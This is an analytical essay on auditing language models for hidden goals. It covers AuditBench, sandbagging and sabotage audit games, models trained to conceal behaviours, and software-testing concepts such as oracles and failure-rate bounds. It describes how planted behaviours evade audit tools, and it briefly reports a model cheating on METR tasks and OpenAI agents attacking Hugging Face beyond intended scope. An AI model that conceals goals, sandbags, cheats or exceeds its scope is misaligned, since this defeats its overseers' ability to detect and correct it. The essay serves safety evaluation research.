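Testing a method on one planted goal gives little evidence of how it would do on others. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore planted 14 behaviours, among them flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and hard-coding the answers to impossible programming tests. They planted each one in four copies of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, making 56 models. Two copies learned the behaviour from example conversations and two from synthetic documents describing it. One copy in each pair then received weaker training against confessing the behaviour, and the other stronger training.

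The auditor was an agent built on another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, or 896 audits per set. It ended each audit with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits when it could only hold ordinary conversations with the audited model. Its best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second model write many unfinished texts for the audited model to continue outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered the network's internals did less well overall. One that was supposed to make the model more honest reduced the success rate to 22.3%, because the model often reported faults it did not have and the agent followed these false leads.

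Tools that read a model's internals did help with some models. In one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 audits through conversation alone, in eight with a sparse autoencoder, and in 14 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. But the agent found it in 15 of 16 audits with the best text-completion tool, which uses only the model's outputs.

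Results differed widely between behaviours, which the overall averages do not show. With no extra tools, the agent found a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits but a tendency to defer to mistaken users in only 17. When it could read reports from Petri, an open-source Anthropic tool that uses AI agents to hold long test conversations with a model, it found the deference in 41 audits and the concern for animals in 37.

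How a model had learned its behaviour mattered just as much. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of audits of models trained on synthetic documents, probably because training on thousands of documents about its own behaviour makes a model write similar text when prompted. For models trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confessing, the average score across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

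*Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports a slightly higher score, 59%, for a method that attaches a small trained component to the network to make it report what it has learned. In its comparison, the next-best method scored 53% and the best existing method using internals scored 44%. Since Sheshadri and colleagues had reported 58.0% for text completion, the new method's lead could be six points or only one. *WaXup* (2026) uses a different scoring procedure, in which 56 smaller models with the same behaviours each answer 50 fixed questions and a grader decides whether the answers identify the planted behaviour. No investigator is involved, so its scores are not directly comparable with the agent's.

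### False alarms

Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour, so the auditor never has to decide whether there is anything to find, as an auditor of a real model does. Someone who reported a hidden behaviour in every model would have a perfect detection score but would be useless for telling which real models have one.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. Auditors received five models, two trained to sandbag and three normal ones. Using the models' behaviour and internals, they identified one of the two sandbagging models but also wrongly flagged all three normal models, so they classified one of the five correctly. When they were also allowed to train the models, they classified two correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would have averaged 2.5 correct.

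Auditors did much better in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), which used a game to test the audits Anthropic performs before releasing a model. The team trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, but did not train them to hide it. Two other versions were benign. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts for the audit, and a researcher with two hours to study the results classified all five models correctly.

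The automated audit alone flagged only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually detected sabotage in individual transcripts from the other two, but averaging the scores and summarising thousands of transcripts hid this evidence. The benign models also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models, which made the averages less useful. The researcher found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

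Narrow goals are harder to find. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models trained to favour a particular party under particular conditions. Auditors who studied only the models' behaviour detected the loyalty only when they knew whom the models favoured, and even then rarely.

The table separates audits of behaviour alone from those that also used internals or training data.

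| Planted goal | Auditor | Access beyond behaviour | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a reward model | One human team | None | 0 of 1 |
| Exploiting a reward model | Three human teams | Weights and training data | 3 of 3 |
| Exploiting a reward model | Automated agent | Internals and training data | 13%, or 42% with pooled findings |
| AuditBench behaviours | Automated agent | None | 35.5%, or 58.0% with the best tool |
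| AuditBench behaviours | Automated agent | Internals | 59% with an introspection adapter |
| Overt sabotage | Automated audit | None | 1 of 3 |
| Overt sabotage | Automated audit and a researcher | None | 3 of 3 |
| Underperforming on tests | One human team | Internals | 1 of 2, with 3 false alarms |

The rows do not show that one kind of access is generally better. The human teams in the reward-model game did better with weights and training data, but that comparison involves one model and only one team without such access. Across AuditBench's 56 models, the best scores with and without access to internals are nearly equal. None of AuditBench's tools gave the agent the training data, which was very useful in the reward-model game.

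### From planted goals to natural ones

Developers who use planted goals to estimate how well an audit would detect unintended ones have to assume something like the coupling effect in mutation testing. The weaker version of this assumption is that a method that finds more planted goals than another will also find more unintended ones, which is enough for choosing between methods. A developer who says "our audit would probably have found it" needs the stronger version, that the audit would find about the same share of unintended goals as of planted ones.

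There are good reasons to expect some coupling between detecting planted goals and detecting natural ones. Any goal, whatever its origin, has to affect behaviour in some situation to count as a goal, so a method that provokes varied behaviour has some chance of revealing it. Just and colleagues found that test suites that detected more mutants also tended to detect more real faults, even though most mutants look nothing like real faults. Auditing agents have also found behaviour that nobody planted. For example, Anthropic's conversation agent found that Claude 4 tended to drift towards spiritual themes. This shows that the method can find natural behaviours, but the share it finds is unknown because nobody knows how many it missed.

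Planted goals may even be harder to find than unintended ones in some respects. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess, whereas the CoinRun agent did nothing to hide that it was running to the wall. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model trained directly to underperform need not reason about doing so, which removes a clue an auditor might otherwise find in its written reasoning. A model that developed the same strategy on its own might leave that clue, or it might adapt to resist the auditors.

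A serious objection to the coupling assumption is that people choose the planted goals. Somebody thought of each of AuditBench's 14 behaviours and could describe it in a sentence, so an auditor who makes ten guesses has a fair chance of thinking of it too. Training may produce goals that don't match any familiar idea. Even in a game as simple as CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues needed a specially built wall to tell which proxy goal their agents had learned.

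Planting a goal also creates evidence that natural training does not. In the reward-model game, an auditor could search the training data for documents about the biases. The CoinRun agent learned its proxy goal from levels where the coin was always in the same place, and nothing in those levels described the goal.

### Traces left by the planting

Researchers usually plant a goal by fine-tuning a model (training it further) on a small set of examples about one subject. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed that this leaves a strong trace in the model's activations. They gave the original and fine-tuned models the same random web text and subtracted one set of activations from the other. Although the text was unrelated to the planted behaviour, the average difference over the first few words often revealed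 the subject of the fine-tuning. Adding this difference to the activations of a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking cakes made it mention baking in answers to unrelated requests.

Minder and colleagues tested 33 models. An AI agent that could see these differences identified the general subject of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only converse with the models, and its details over 30 times better. A method that scores this well might be detecting the fine-tuning instead of the goal. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the mark left by fine-tuning, but sometimes made the model learn the intended behaviour less well.

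Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, then separated the effect of the behaviour on detection from the effect of how it was planted. They chose three harmless behaviours, such as steering conversations about food towards Italian dishes, and planted each in small language models by seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. If detection depended only on the behaviour and how often it appeared, the seven versions of each behaviour should have been about equally easy to detect.

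The versions differed widely in how easily the behaviour could be detected, and the ranking of the training methods changed from one behaviour to another. One method added the behaviour to the data for an ordinary stage of the model's development, which is closer to how a natural goal might arise, and its models were often among the hardest to detect the behaviour in. Detection also fell when a new model of a different type learned the behaviour by imitating one of the planted models. Activation oracles identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models and 16.3% of the time in the imitators. Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably make detection harder, contrary to what Minder and colleagues had found.

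Despite these results, natural goals may not always be harder to detect. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that fine-tuning can damage a model so badly that it repeats itself in ordinary conversation, and that this damage can hide the planted behaviour from some tools. They examined 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models with the logit lens, which translates intermediate activations into the words they make most likely. The more closely a model matched the original in knowledge and conversation, the better the logit lens revealed its planted behaviour (the rank correlation with a test of general knowledge was 0.76). Behaviour could therefore be easier to detect with this tool in a more realistic model.

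A detection score therefore depends on the training recipe as well as the goal and the auditor, and researchers do not know which recipe best imitates ordinary training. The models in these two studies were also small, most with one or two billion parameters, and their behaviours were simple.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct comparison in *Would this change your answer?*. They started with unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations and looked for its causes by editing the prompts. For example, the language model Gemma wrongly described the range of the function randomNum in 26 of 30 answers. The function had two parameters named "max" and "min". When the experimenters renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 answers, so the misleading names had caused it.

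The pipeline produced thousands of such experiments. Karvonen and colleagues then asked AI agents to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Some agents saw only the conversation, while others could also use sparse autoencoders, activation oracles or natural language autoencoders. All three tools had helped auditors in games with planted behaviour, but none improved the predictions here. Changing the predicting agent and optimising the tools' settings overnight made no difference.

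Karvonen and colleagues suggest a reason for the contrast. A planted behaviour often shows up as an idea that is active in the network but absent from the conversation, such as a word the model was trained to keep secret, so an auditor can look for ideas that don't belong. The cause of a natural behaviour is often something in the conversation, like the name "max", so nothing looks out of place. The tools usually detected both the cause and the behaviour, but hardly ever showed that one led to the other.

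This is good evidence against assuming that a tool's score on planted behaviour carries over to natural behaviour, but it doesn't establish whether the same is true for goals. Most of the natural behaviours were mistakes and habits, and predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from discovering a hidden goal. The agents that saw only the conversation may also have had most of the useful information already. The study also found and tested causes for thousands of natural behaviours by editing prompts, which needs no access to the network's internals.

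### A score of 90%

Suppose a method finds 90 of 100 planted goals. If the sample was representative, the method would find about 90% of further goals of the same kinds, planted in the same way in similar models. Auditors can also use the score to compare the method fairly with any other they tried on the same 100 models with the same rate of false alarms.

A detection method that finds 90% of planted goals might always find nine kinds of goal and never find a tenth, rather than have a 90% chance of finding each goal. If the misses were independent, repeating the audit three times would reduce the chance of missing a goal to one in 1,000, but all three audits would still miss a goal of the tenth kind. Planting the same few behaviours in many more models would not reveal other kinds that the method always misses.

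Nor does a clean audit by this method mean that the audited model is 90% likely to have no unintended goal. That probability also depends on how likely such a goal was beforehand and on how often the method raises false alarms. Let π be the probability, before the audit, that the model has an unintended goal, d the probability that the audit detects such a goal, and f the probability that it accuses a model without one. After a clean audit, the probability that the model has an unintended goal is

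π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)(1 − f)].

With π = 0.2 and f = 0.1, for example, a clean audit reduces the probability from 20% to about 2.7% if d = 0.9. But d has to be the detection rate for natural goals, and a method that finds 90% of planted goals may find far fewer natural ones. If it finds 30% of natural goals, a clean audit reduces the probability only to about 16%. If it finds 10%, the same as its false alarm rate, the probability stays at 20%.

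A developer can avoid relying on an unknown d by making a narrower claim about a stated kind of goal. Treutlein and colleagues did this when they concluded that their audit would probably detect a current Claude model that was overtly trying to sabotage Anthropic. They planted this goal in versions of a recent Claude model and used nearly the same procedure as in a real audit, so the conclusion requires little extrapolation. However, it rests on only three such models, and they left subtle sabotage, concealment and models that notice the audit for future work.

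## Judging behaviour without a specification

Researchers who plant a goal in a model can tell whether an audit reached the right answer because they know what they planted. Nobody knows the right answer in this way for an ordinary agent. An auditor who finds that a coding assistant deletes old log files has to decide whether its developers wanted that, and the developers may never have thought about it. Software testers call this the oracle problem and have several ways of working around it.

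### Programs whose answers nobody knows

Elaine Weyuker described the problem in *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982). People write some programs because they do not know the answer. A tester can run a program that calculates the trillionth digit of π, but has nothing to compare the result with. Weyuker called a program non-testable if it has no oracle, or if getting one would be too difficult in practice.

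In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015), Barr, Harman and colleagues counted 694 publications on oracles and related topics from 1978 to 2012. Nearly half (317) dealt with judging programs against a formal specification, a check that a computer can do. Yet most testers in industry have no formal specification, so a person has to check the outputs.

An oracle is sound if every output it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts every correct output. An oracle for the leap-year program that checks only whether the answer is "leap" or "common" is complete but not sound, because it accepts "leap" for 1900, which was a common year. An oracle that accepts only 1⅓ is not complete if 1.3334 is good enough for the program's users.

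*Programs, Tests, and Oracles* (Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl, 2011) showed that the choice of oracle can reverse a comparison between two test sets. The example program receives a number from −49 to 50 at each step and should output the number from the step before, but mistakenly doubles it. One tester runs all 100 one-step tests, while another runs a single random two-step test.

If the oracle checks only the output, the first tester never finds the fault, because the doubled number does not appear until the second step. The second tester finds it with probability 0.99. If the oracle also checks the stored number, the first tester always finds the fault, and the second finds it with probability 0.9999. Staats and colleagues therefore propose judging the adequacy of a test set and an oracle together. An evaluator who checks only whether a coding agent's program works will not notice that the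 agent copied the program from a file it was not supposed to open, no matter how many tasks the evaluator sets.

### A second program as judge

One substitute for an oracle is another program written independently for the same purpose, which Davis and Weyuker called a pseudo-oracle. The tester runs both programs on the same input and investigates any difference in their outputs. With three or more versions, the majority answer can serve as the expected one. DeepXplore applied the same idea to neural networks by searching for inputs on which similar networks gave different outputs.

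If two programs disagree, at least one is wrong, but agreement proves little if the programmers could have made the same mistake. Two people who both forgot the century rule would write leap-year programs that agree on every year. Similarly, a tester could compare ten CoinRun agents trained from different random starting values, but all ten could easily run to the end wall because the coin was beside it in their training levels. An agent trained with the coin in other places would be a much better comparison, but a tester who thought of training one would already suspect the problem.

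Testers can also compare a program's behaviour with that of an earlier version to check that a change has not broken anything that used to work. For an agent that has gone through further training, this comparison would reveal new behaviour but would not detect any unintended goal the earlier version already had.

### Partial oracles

A partial oracle can identify some outputs as wrong but can't determine whether the rest are correct. The simplest rely on rules that hold for nearly all programs, such as that a program should not crash. A tester can feed a program millions of random inputs and look for crashes without knowing what the program is for. But even this rule depends on context. Barr and colleagues point out that a crash may be the desired result in a system for finding crashes. Similarly, breaking into a server is normally a serious violation for an agent, but it is the assigned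 task in some security evaluations.

Testers can also derive rules from the program's own behaviour. A tool called Daikon runs a program many times and reports statements that were true on every run, which the tester can check on later runs. People are supposed to discard the incorrect rules, but in one study they misclassified half of those Daikon had inferred from a set of Java programs. If a similar tool were applied to a CoinRun agent in training, it could report that every successful episode ends beside the wall. A tester who accepted that rule would be using the proxy goal as the specification.

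### Relations between outputs

A tester who doesn't know the correct output may still know how the output should change when the input changes. A rule describing such a change is called a metamorphic relation, and checking a program against it is called metamorphic testing. For example, e<sup>a</sup> × e<sup>−a</sup> = 1 for every number a, so a tester can check a program that computes e<sup>x</sup> by running it on 0.3 and −0.3 and multiplying the results, without knowing what either result should be. If the product differs from 1 by more than rounding error, the program is wrong.

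The relations do not have to be numerical equations. For example, a search for pages containing either of two words should find at least as many pages as a search for one of them. Researchers have tested Google and Yahoo with such relations, even though nobody knows every page a search engine should return. For programs that involve chance, the tester can compare statistics over many runs instead of single outputs.

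Metamorphic relations suit trained agents well because the tester needs to know only what the agent's behaviour should and should not depend on. In CoinRun, changing the background should not change where the agent goes, but moving the coin should. The agent that runs to the wall satisfies the first relation and violates the second. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues built a language model to fail under one label. The relevant relation for that model is that changing the label on a question should not change the answer.

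But an agent can satisfy a relation by being consistently wrong. Suppose an assistant steers every customer towards the same bank, and a tester checks that its advice does not change with the customer's name. The assistant passes because the advice is the same for every name.

### Adequacy when only relations are available

*Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing* (Fu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to measure how thorough a set of metamorphic tests is. Nobody can list all of a program's necessary properties, so it is impossible to calculate what share of them the tests check. Fu and colleagues instead define "relatively" adequate testing, which combines an ordinary coverage criterion with a minimum number of different metamorphic relations.

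Let E be the set of elements that the ordinary criterion requires the tests to cover, such as the program's statements, and let k be the number of relations the tester wants for each. For an element r, find the test that covers r and has been checked against the most relations, and let m(r) be that number of relations (or 0 if no test covers r). The adequacy score is then

(1/|E|) × Σ min(1, m(r)/k),

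where the sum is over every r in E.

Their example is a program with eight statements that calculates sines and cosines, with k = 3. The tests miss one statement. For two others, the best test was checked against one relation, and for the remaining five it was checked against two. The score is (0 + 2 × ⅓ + 5 × ⅔)/8 = 0.5, whereas plain statement coverage would be 0.875. (Fu and colleagues print 11/24, apparently because of a slip in one term.)

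In tests on seven programs with planted faults, test sets that scored higher on the measure usually found more of the faults. Working systematically through the programs' written specifications also produced many relations, including 142 for a 107-line phone-billing program and 25,168 for the text-search tool grep.

A full score still proves nothing about correctness, as their sine and cosine program can show. They give it five relations:

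- Adding 360° to the angle leaves the output unchanged.
- Reversing the sign of the angle reverses the sign of the sine.
- The cosine of any angle from 90° to 270° is no greater than the sine of any angle from 0° to 180°.
- The cosine never rises as the angle increases from 0° to 180°, and stays between −1 and 1.
- The squares of the sine and cosine of the same angle add up to 1.

Suppose the programmer mistakenly triples every angle before calculating either function. The program satisfies the first, second and fifth relations for every angle, but checking the fourth exposes the mistake, because the output for cosine is −1 at 60° and 1 at 120°. Suppose instead that the program replaces each angle x with x + 10° × sin(2x). This program satisfies all five relations for every angle, yet its outputs are wrong except at multiples of 90°. Checking the relations at more angles would never reveal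 the mistake, but one known answer would be enough. For example, the sine of 30° is 0.5, and the program gives about 0.62.

### A missing statement and a missing definition

Fu and colleagues could find thousands of relations because their programs had specifications. Evaluators of a trained agent may lack a full statement of what the agent should do, and they may also lack a definition of "goal" that would let them check that a goal is absent.

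An adequacy criterion C(p, s, t) scores a test set t for a program p against a specification s, so it is undefined without s. Structural criteria tend to hide the need for a specification because they ignore s. A program that squares its input gets full statement coverage from a single test, whether the specification requires squares or doubles. Since the score is the same even for specifications the program violates, it cannot be evidence that the program meets a particular one. Detecting a violation takes an oracle, which would reject an output of 9 for an input of 3 if the specification requires doubles.

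The CoinRun experimenters had a full statement of the intended behaviour, "reach the coin", but no definition of "goal" that they could compute in a game of that size.

Suppose evaluators had a perfect method for finding goals, and it showed that an email assistant was working to shorten its user's meetings. They still wouldn't know whether this goal was unintended, because that depends on what the designers wanted.

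### Why the training reward is not a specification

The reward used in training seems to fill the first gap. Developers choose it before training, it does not depend on the resulting policy, and it scores everything the agent does. We could count an agent's behaviour as right whenever it earns the full reward.

But in CoinRun's training levels, an agent that goes to the wall meets this specification as perfectly as one that goes to the coin, so we cannot use the specification to detect that the first agent has an unintended goal. The reward rule was right here, but training applied it only in levels where both goals led to the same place.

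For a language model, the rule used to judge behaviour may be wrong. A reward model that favours recipes with chocolate will give a high score to a soup recipe that includes it, so it is an unsound oracle even for the answers it scored in training. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a proof by Skalse and colleagues that increasing an imperfect reward can reduce the true one unless strong conditions hold. It also cites experiments by Gao and colleagues in which stronger optimisation of such a reward first improved performance by a more trusted standard and then made it worse.

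Weyuker proposed a test of whether a set of examples describes a program well enough. As Barr and colleagues explain it, the tester gives the examples to a procedure that infers a program from them. The examples are adequate for a program P and a specification S if the inferred program is equivalent to both. The test fits trained agents closely because training also infers a program from examples. Training on 100,000 levels produced an agent that ran to the wall, so those levels did not adequately describe the goal of reaching the coin. The test is much less useful for proving that examples are adequate, because nobody can decide in general whether two programs are equivalent.

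### Documents that describe intended behaviour

Engineers who build safety-critical systems had noticed the missing specification before language models became common. In *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019) suggested specifying the test data instead. For a self-driving car, developers might agree that 40% of the test images should show fine days, 30% fine nights, 20% rainy days and 10% rainy nights. They would also set a required accuracy for each condition, such as recognising 90% of pedestrians on fine days and 85% on fine nights. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a working group that included engineers from Airbus, Renault and the French railways still listed "specifiability" among its seven main challenges.

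Specified test data works for recognising pedestrians because people can agree on the right answer for each image. Developers of language models mostly describe the behaviour they want in prose instead. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models are public examples, and they are the closest thing these models have to a specification s. But a document written for people is often partial and ambiguous, as Barr and colleagues note of software documentation in general, and two sensible readers may disagree about whether an answer complies with it.

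*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) measured how often such problems arise when a document's principles conflict. For example, honesty and kindness can conflict when a manager asks a model for a frank assessment of a nervous employee's work. The study generated more than 300,000 scenarios that forced a choice between values and collected responses from 12 leading models. It found principles that contradicted each other, passages too vague to distinguish better responses from worse ones, and wording that models interpreted differently.

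Where the models disagreed strongly, their responses violated the specification 5 to 13 times as often as elsewhere. Comparing their responses is therefore an easy way to find passages that need rewriting, and it works for the same reason as comparing independently written programs. It also has the same weakness, because it cannot detect a passage that all 12 models misread in the same way. The scenarios were chosen to be difficult, so the figures don't measure how common violations are in ordinary use.

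The study tested the documents as much as the models. Software engineers get a similar benefit from a method developed by Prowell and Poore, which has them work through every possible sequence of inputs and write down the required output for each. This tends to reveal missing and inconsistent requirements before anyone runs the program. But the number of sequences grows exponentially even for small programs, and nobody could work through every possible conversation.

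### Language models as judges

Evaluators usually have too many transcripts to read, so they give a written document or a list of criteria to another language model and have it judge the transcripts. That model is then the oracle, and its verdicts depend only partly on the text it was given.

A judge that gives different verdicts on the same transcript can still be reliable if the tester takes the majority of many verdicts. Barr and colleagues define an oracle that is right only with some probability, and show that repeated verdicts can make it as trustworthy as the tester likes if that probability is clearly above one half. If a judge is right about a transcript 60% of the time, the majority of 101 independent verdicts will be right about 98% of the time. But if the judge misunderstands the relevant principle and is right only 40% of the time, repetition makes the error more likely, and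 the majority will be right about 2% of the time.

To find where the judge has misread the developers' document, evaluators have to compare its verdicts with those of people who know what the developers meant. They also need to know whether the judge was used in training. Some developers use written principles to generate training feedback, a method known as Constitutional AI. If the same judge scores the agent in both training and testing, the agent has already learned to produce what that judge approves of. A good test result then shows that the training process worked, but it is little evidence that the judge read the document correctly.

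### Two scores that depended on the oracle

Oracles can fail even when the task looks as clear as fixing a bug. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, and a model solves one if its changes to the code pass a set of tests. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, so the oracle was incomplete for at least 16% of the benchmark. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

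The auditors had examined problems where they expected to find faults, so the tests for the other 362 problems are probably better. But developers had relied on these tests for some time, for a task where a person can usually tell whether a solution works. Judging whether an agent has no unintended goal is harder, and an oracle for it can be checked against fewer known right answers.

A second case from 2026 did not involve faulty tests. METR, which measures the abilities of AI agents, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated. METR did not consider these figures robust.

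Here the same model, tasks and transcripts gave two results that differ by a factor of at least 23. The specification is ambiguous, because a cheating run can count as a success if "completing the task" means satisfying the automatic check, but not if it means doing the work the task's author had in mind. Most evaluators interested in unintended goals would want to record the cheating itself, since a model that competently pursues a passing score by forbidden means may be showing the kind of goal they are looking for. A single measure of ability hides that evidence, whether it counts cheating runs as successes or failures.

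### Is there a stable target?

Better documents and judges would reduce these problems, but Großmann argues that they cannot remove them, because human values do not define a single, unchanging target. Somebody has to choose whether a system should follow people's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests or values, which often conflict. Developers then have to find out what people want and what an action will lead to. For example, an AI system might help a drug company improve a protein interaction when an unnoticed pathogen relies on a closely related one. Social norms also change, and widely used AI systems may themselves change the norms by which people judge them.

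Großmann also warns against deciding what was intended after seeing the result. An AI system that had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000 would have done what everyone wanted at the time. If transformers later caused great harm, someone judging by consequences could still call that system misaligned. If nobody fixes the intention in advance, almost any harm can count as unintended, and the claim that a system has no unintended goal cannot be tested.

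Much of this argument is about aligning AI with human values in general, but the claim about unintended goals depends only on what a particular group of designers intended. They can write down their intentions and date the document before testing begins. Software testers already work with changing requirements. When a requirement changes, they replace the oracle's verdicts for the affected inputs and keep the others. An evaluator could likewise report that an agent complied with the March version of a document, even if the June version is different. The document may still be unwise or incomplete, but it gives the tests a fixed standard.

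A developer can make the target narrower still by listing outcomes that the agent must never pursue. Großmann accepts that developers can specify narrow targets, such as restricting an agent to approved actions, and his opening example supports this. When OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation in July 2026, one of them wrote that the exploit was "outside intended scope" and continued anyway. People could see that this was wrong without a complete theory of human values, and an oracle could have detected the attack from a log of network connections.

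Narrow prohibitions are not always easy to apply. Großmann describes a model that has to build a secure chat program without helping anyone attack software. It notices an unknown flaw in a widely used encryption library and avoids the affected function, but an attentive reader can tell from its unusual workaround where the flaw is. Whether the model has broken the rule depends on how one interprets "helping". Similarly, researchers who removed gender stereotypes from a language system had to decide for themselves which associations to remove. They deleted the one between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female".

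Prohibitions are most useful to evaluators when they cover events that a computer can record, such as sending a file outside the company's network or changing a protected setting. The agent must also have an opportunity to break the rule during the test. An agent that has a goal of sending files out will pass any test of the first rule on a computer with no network connection, so the evaluator has to provide a real or convincingly simulated connection and a task that sending the files would help with.

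Long lists of prohibitions are feasible. Kuwajima and colleagues mention a catalogue of 1,469 hazards for computer vision, all entered by hand. But a list is a partial oracle, which accepts everything it does not forbid. If nobody had thought to forbid collecting unneeded keys, an agent could pass a test of every item on such a list and still go out of its way to collect them, as the agent in Langosco and colleagues' game did.

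## What a run of passed tests says about the failure rate

A tester with an oracle, even one that only recognises a short list of forbidden outcomes, can count how often an agent fails and use that count to put an upper limit on its failure rate. This is weaker than proving that the agent never fails, but the tester can do it without knowing how the agent works inside.

### The bound from tests without a failure

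Suppose each run of an agent fails with probability θ. The tester draws N situations independently from the operational profile, the distribution of situations the agent meets in use. Each test passes with probability 1 − θ, so all of them pass with probability (1 − θ)<sup>N</sup>. If

(1 − θ)<sup>N</sup> ≤ α,

then an agent with a failure rate of θ or more has at most a probability α of passing every test. A tester who sees N passes and no failures can therefore reject failure rates of θ or more at confidence 1 − α. Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 − θ) is close to −θ when θ is small, gives

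N ≈ ln(1/α) / θ.

At 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and ln(1/α) is almost exactly 3, so N passed tests put an upper bound of about 3/N on the failure rate. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a thousand takes 2,995 tests, all passed. The same reasoning applies to hours of operation, so ruling out a rate of one failure in a billion hours takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 342,000 years.

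The 95% confidence level describes the testing method, not the particular agent. If a developer tested 1,000 agents that each had a failure rate of exactly one in a thousand, about 50 would pass all 2,995 tests and be wrongly certified.

A tester who decided in advance to tolerate one failure can still establish the same bound, but needs more tests, about 4,740. If the developers retrain the agent to remove the failure, the tester has to start again from zero.

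A bound of one failure in a thousand runs can also permit many failures when an agent is heavily used. If people run the agent 100 million times a day, it could fail 100,000 times a day without exceeding the bound. To limit the expected number to one a day, the tester would need about 300 million passed tests, as many runs as users make in three days.

### Random tests and chosen tests

Most testers divide the inputs into subdomains and try a few from each, which is called partition testing, rather than drawing tests at random. In 1984, Joe Duran and Simeon Ntafos compared the two methods and found almost no difference, even though random tests could miss a whole subdomain. Hamlet and Taylor (1990) tried to find out why in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*.

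If subdomain i has failure rate θ<sub>i</sub> and receives n<sub>i</sub> tests, partition testing finds at least one failure with probability

1 − (1 − θ<sub>1</sub>)<sup>n<sub>1</sub></sup> × (1 − θ<sub>2</sub>)<sup>n<sub>2</sub></sup> × … × (1 − θ<sub>K</sub>)<sup>n<sub>K</sub></sup>,

while n random tests do so with probability 1 − (1 − θ)<sup>n</sup>. Take 25 equally likely subdomains and an overall failure rate of 1%, with all the failures in one subdomain. That subdomain must then fail 25% of the time. One test in each subdomain finds a failure with probability 0.25, and 25 random tests find one with probability 0.22. The gap is largest when the bad subdomain always fails. With 100 subdomains, one test in each is then certain to find the failure, but 100 random tests still find it 63% of the time.

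Duran and Ntafos simulated testing with 25 or 50 subdomains of varying size and one test in each. In each subdomain, the program had a 2% chance of failing on nearly all inputs and otherwise failed on fewer than 4.9% of them. When Hamlet and Taylor repeated the simulation with 25 subdomains, partition testing found a failure with probability 0.75 and random testing with probability 0.66. About 32 random tests were as likely to find a failure as 25 partition tests, so random testing could easily take less work overall, since nobody has to design subdomains for it.

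These simulated programs failed about 4% of the time, far too often for a released program. Hamlet and Taylor therefore tried other models, and partition testing did better when the failures were concentrated in subdomains that random tests seldom reached. In one version it found a failure with probability 0.71, compared with 0.48 for random testing. In another, 24 subdomains were hard to reach and the overall failure rate was low. Partition testing was clearly better if each of the 24 had at least a 1% chance of failing on every input, but random testing was better if that chance was only 0.1%.

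The effectiveness of partition testing depended much less on whether subdomains were revealing, meaning that all the inputs in a subdomain behaved alike. Letting the failure rates of the bad subdomains fall as low as 20%, instead of 90%, reduced effectiveness by at most 22%. Hamlet and Taylor concluded that partition testing has an advantage only when the tester puts extra tests where failures are likely. They recommended "suspicion testing", which concentrates on, for example, code written by the least experienced programmer or a routine that has failed before.

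Even well-chosen tests give little confidence when they all pass. One passed test in each of 100 subdomains gives high confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 25. For 99% confidence in a rate below one in a million, a tester needs about 4.6 million passed tests drawn from the operational profile, and no choice of subdomains makes up for running far fewer. Tests that exposed a fault are especially uninformative after the repair, because developers have made sure the program passes them.

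Writing 500 scenarios designed to tempt an agent into misbehaving is useful, but 500 passes would not show that the failure rate is below 3/500, because the scenarios are not a random sample of what the agent will meet. Random sampling, however, will probably miss a catastrophic failure that is rare enough. Hamlet and Taylor accept that partition testing is the only way to look for such failures.

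### One failure in a billion hours

Aircraft designers have to show that some systems fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure over 30 years. Two papers from 1993 examined whether anyone could show that software meets that requirement.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a 10<sup>−9</sup> probability of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so a tester running one copy would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see it fail once. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would still be 114 years.

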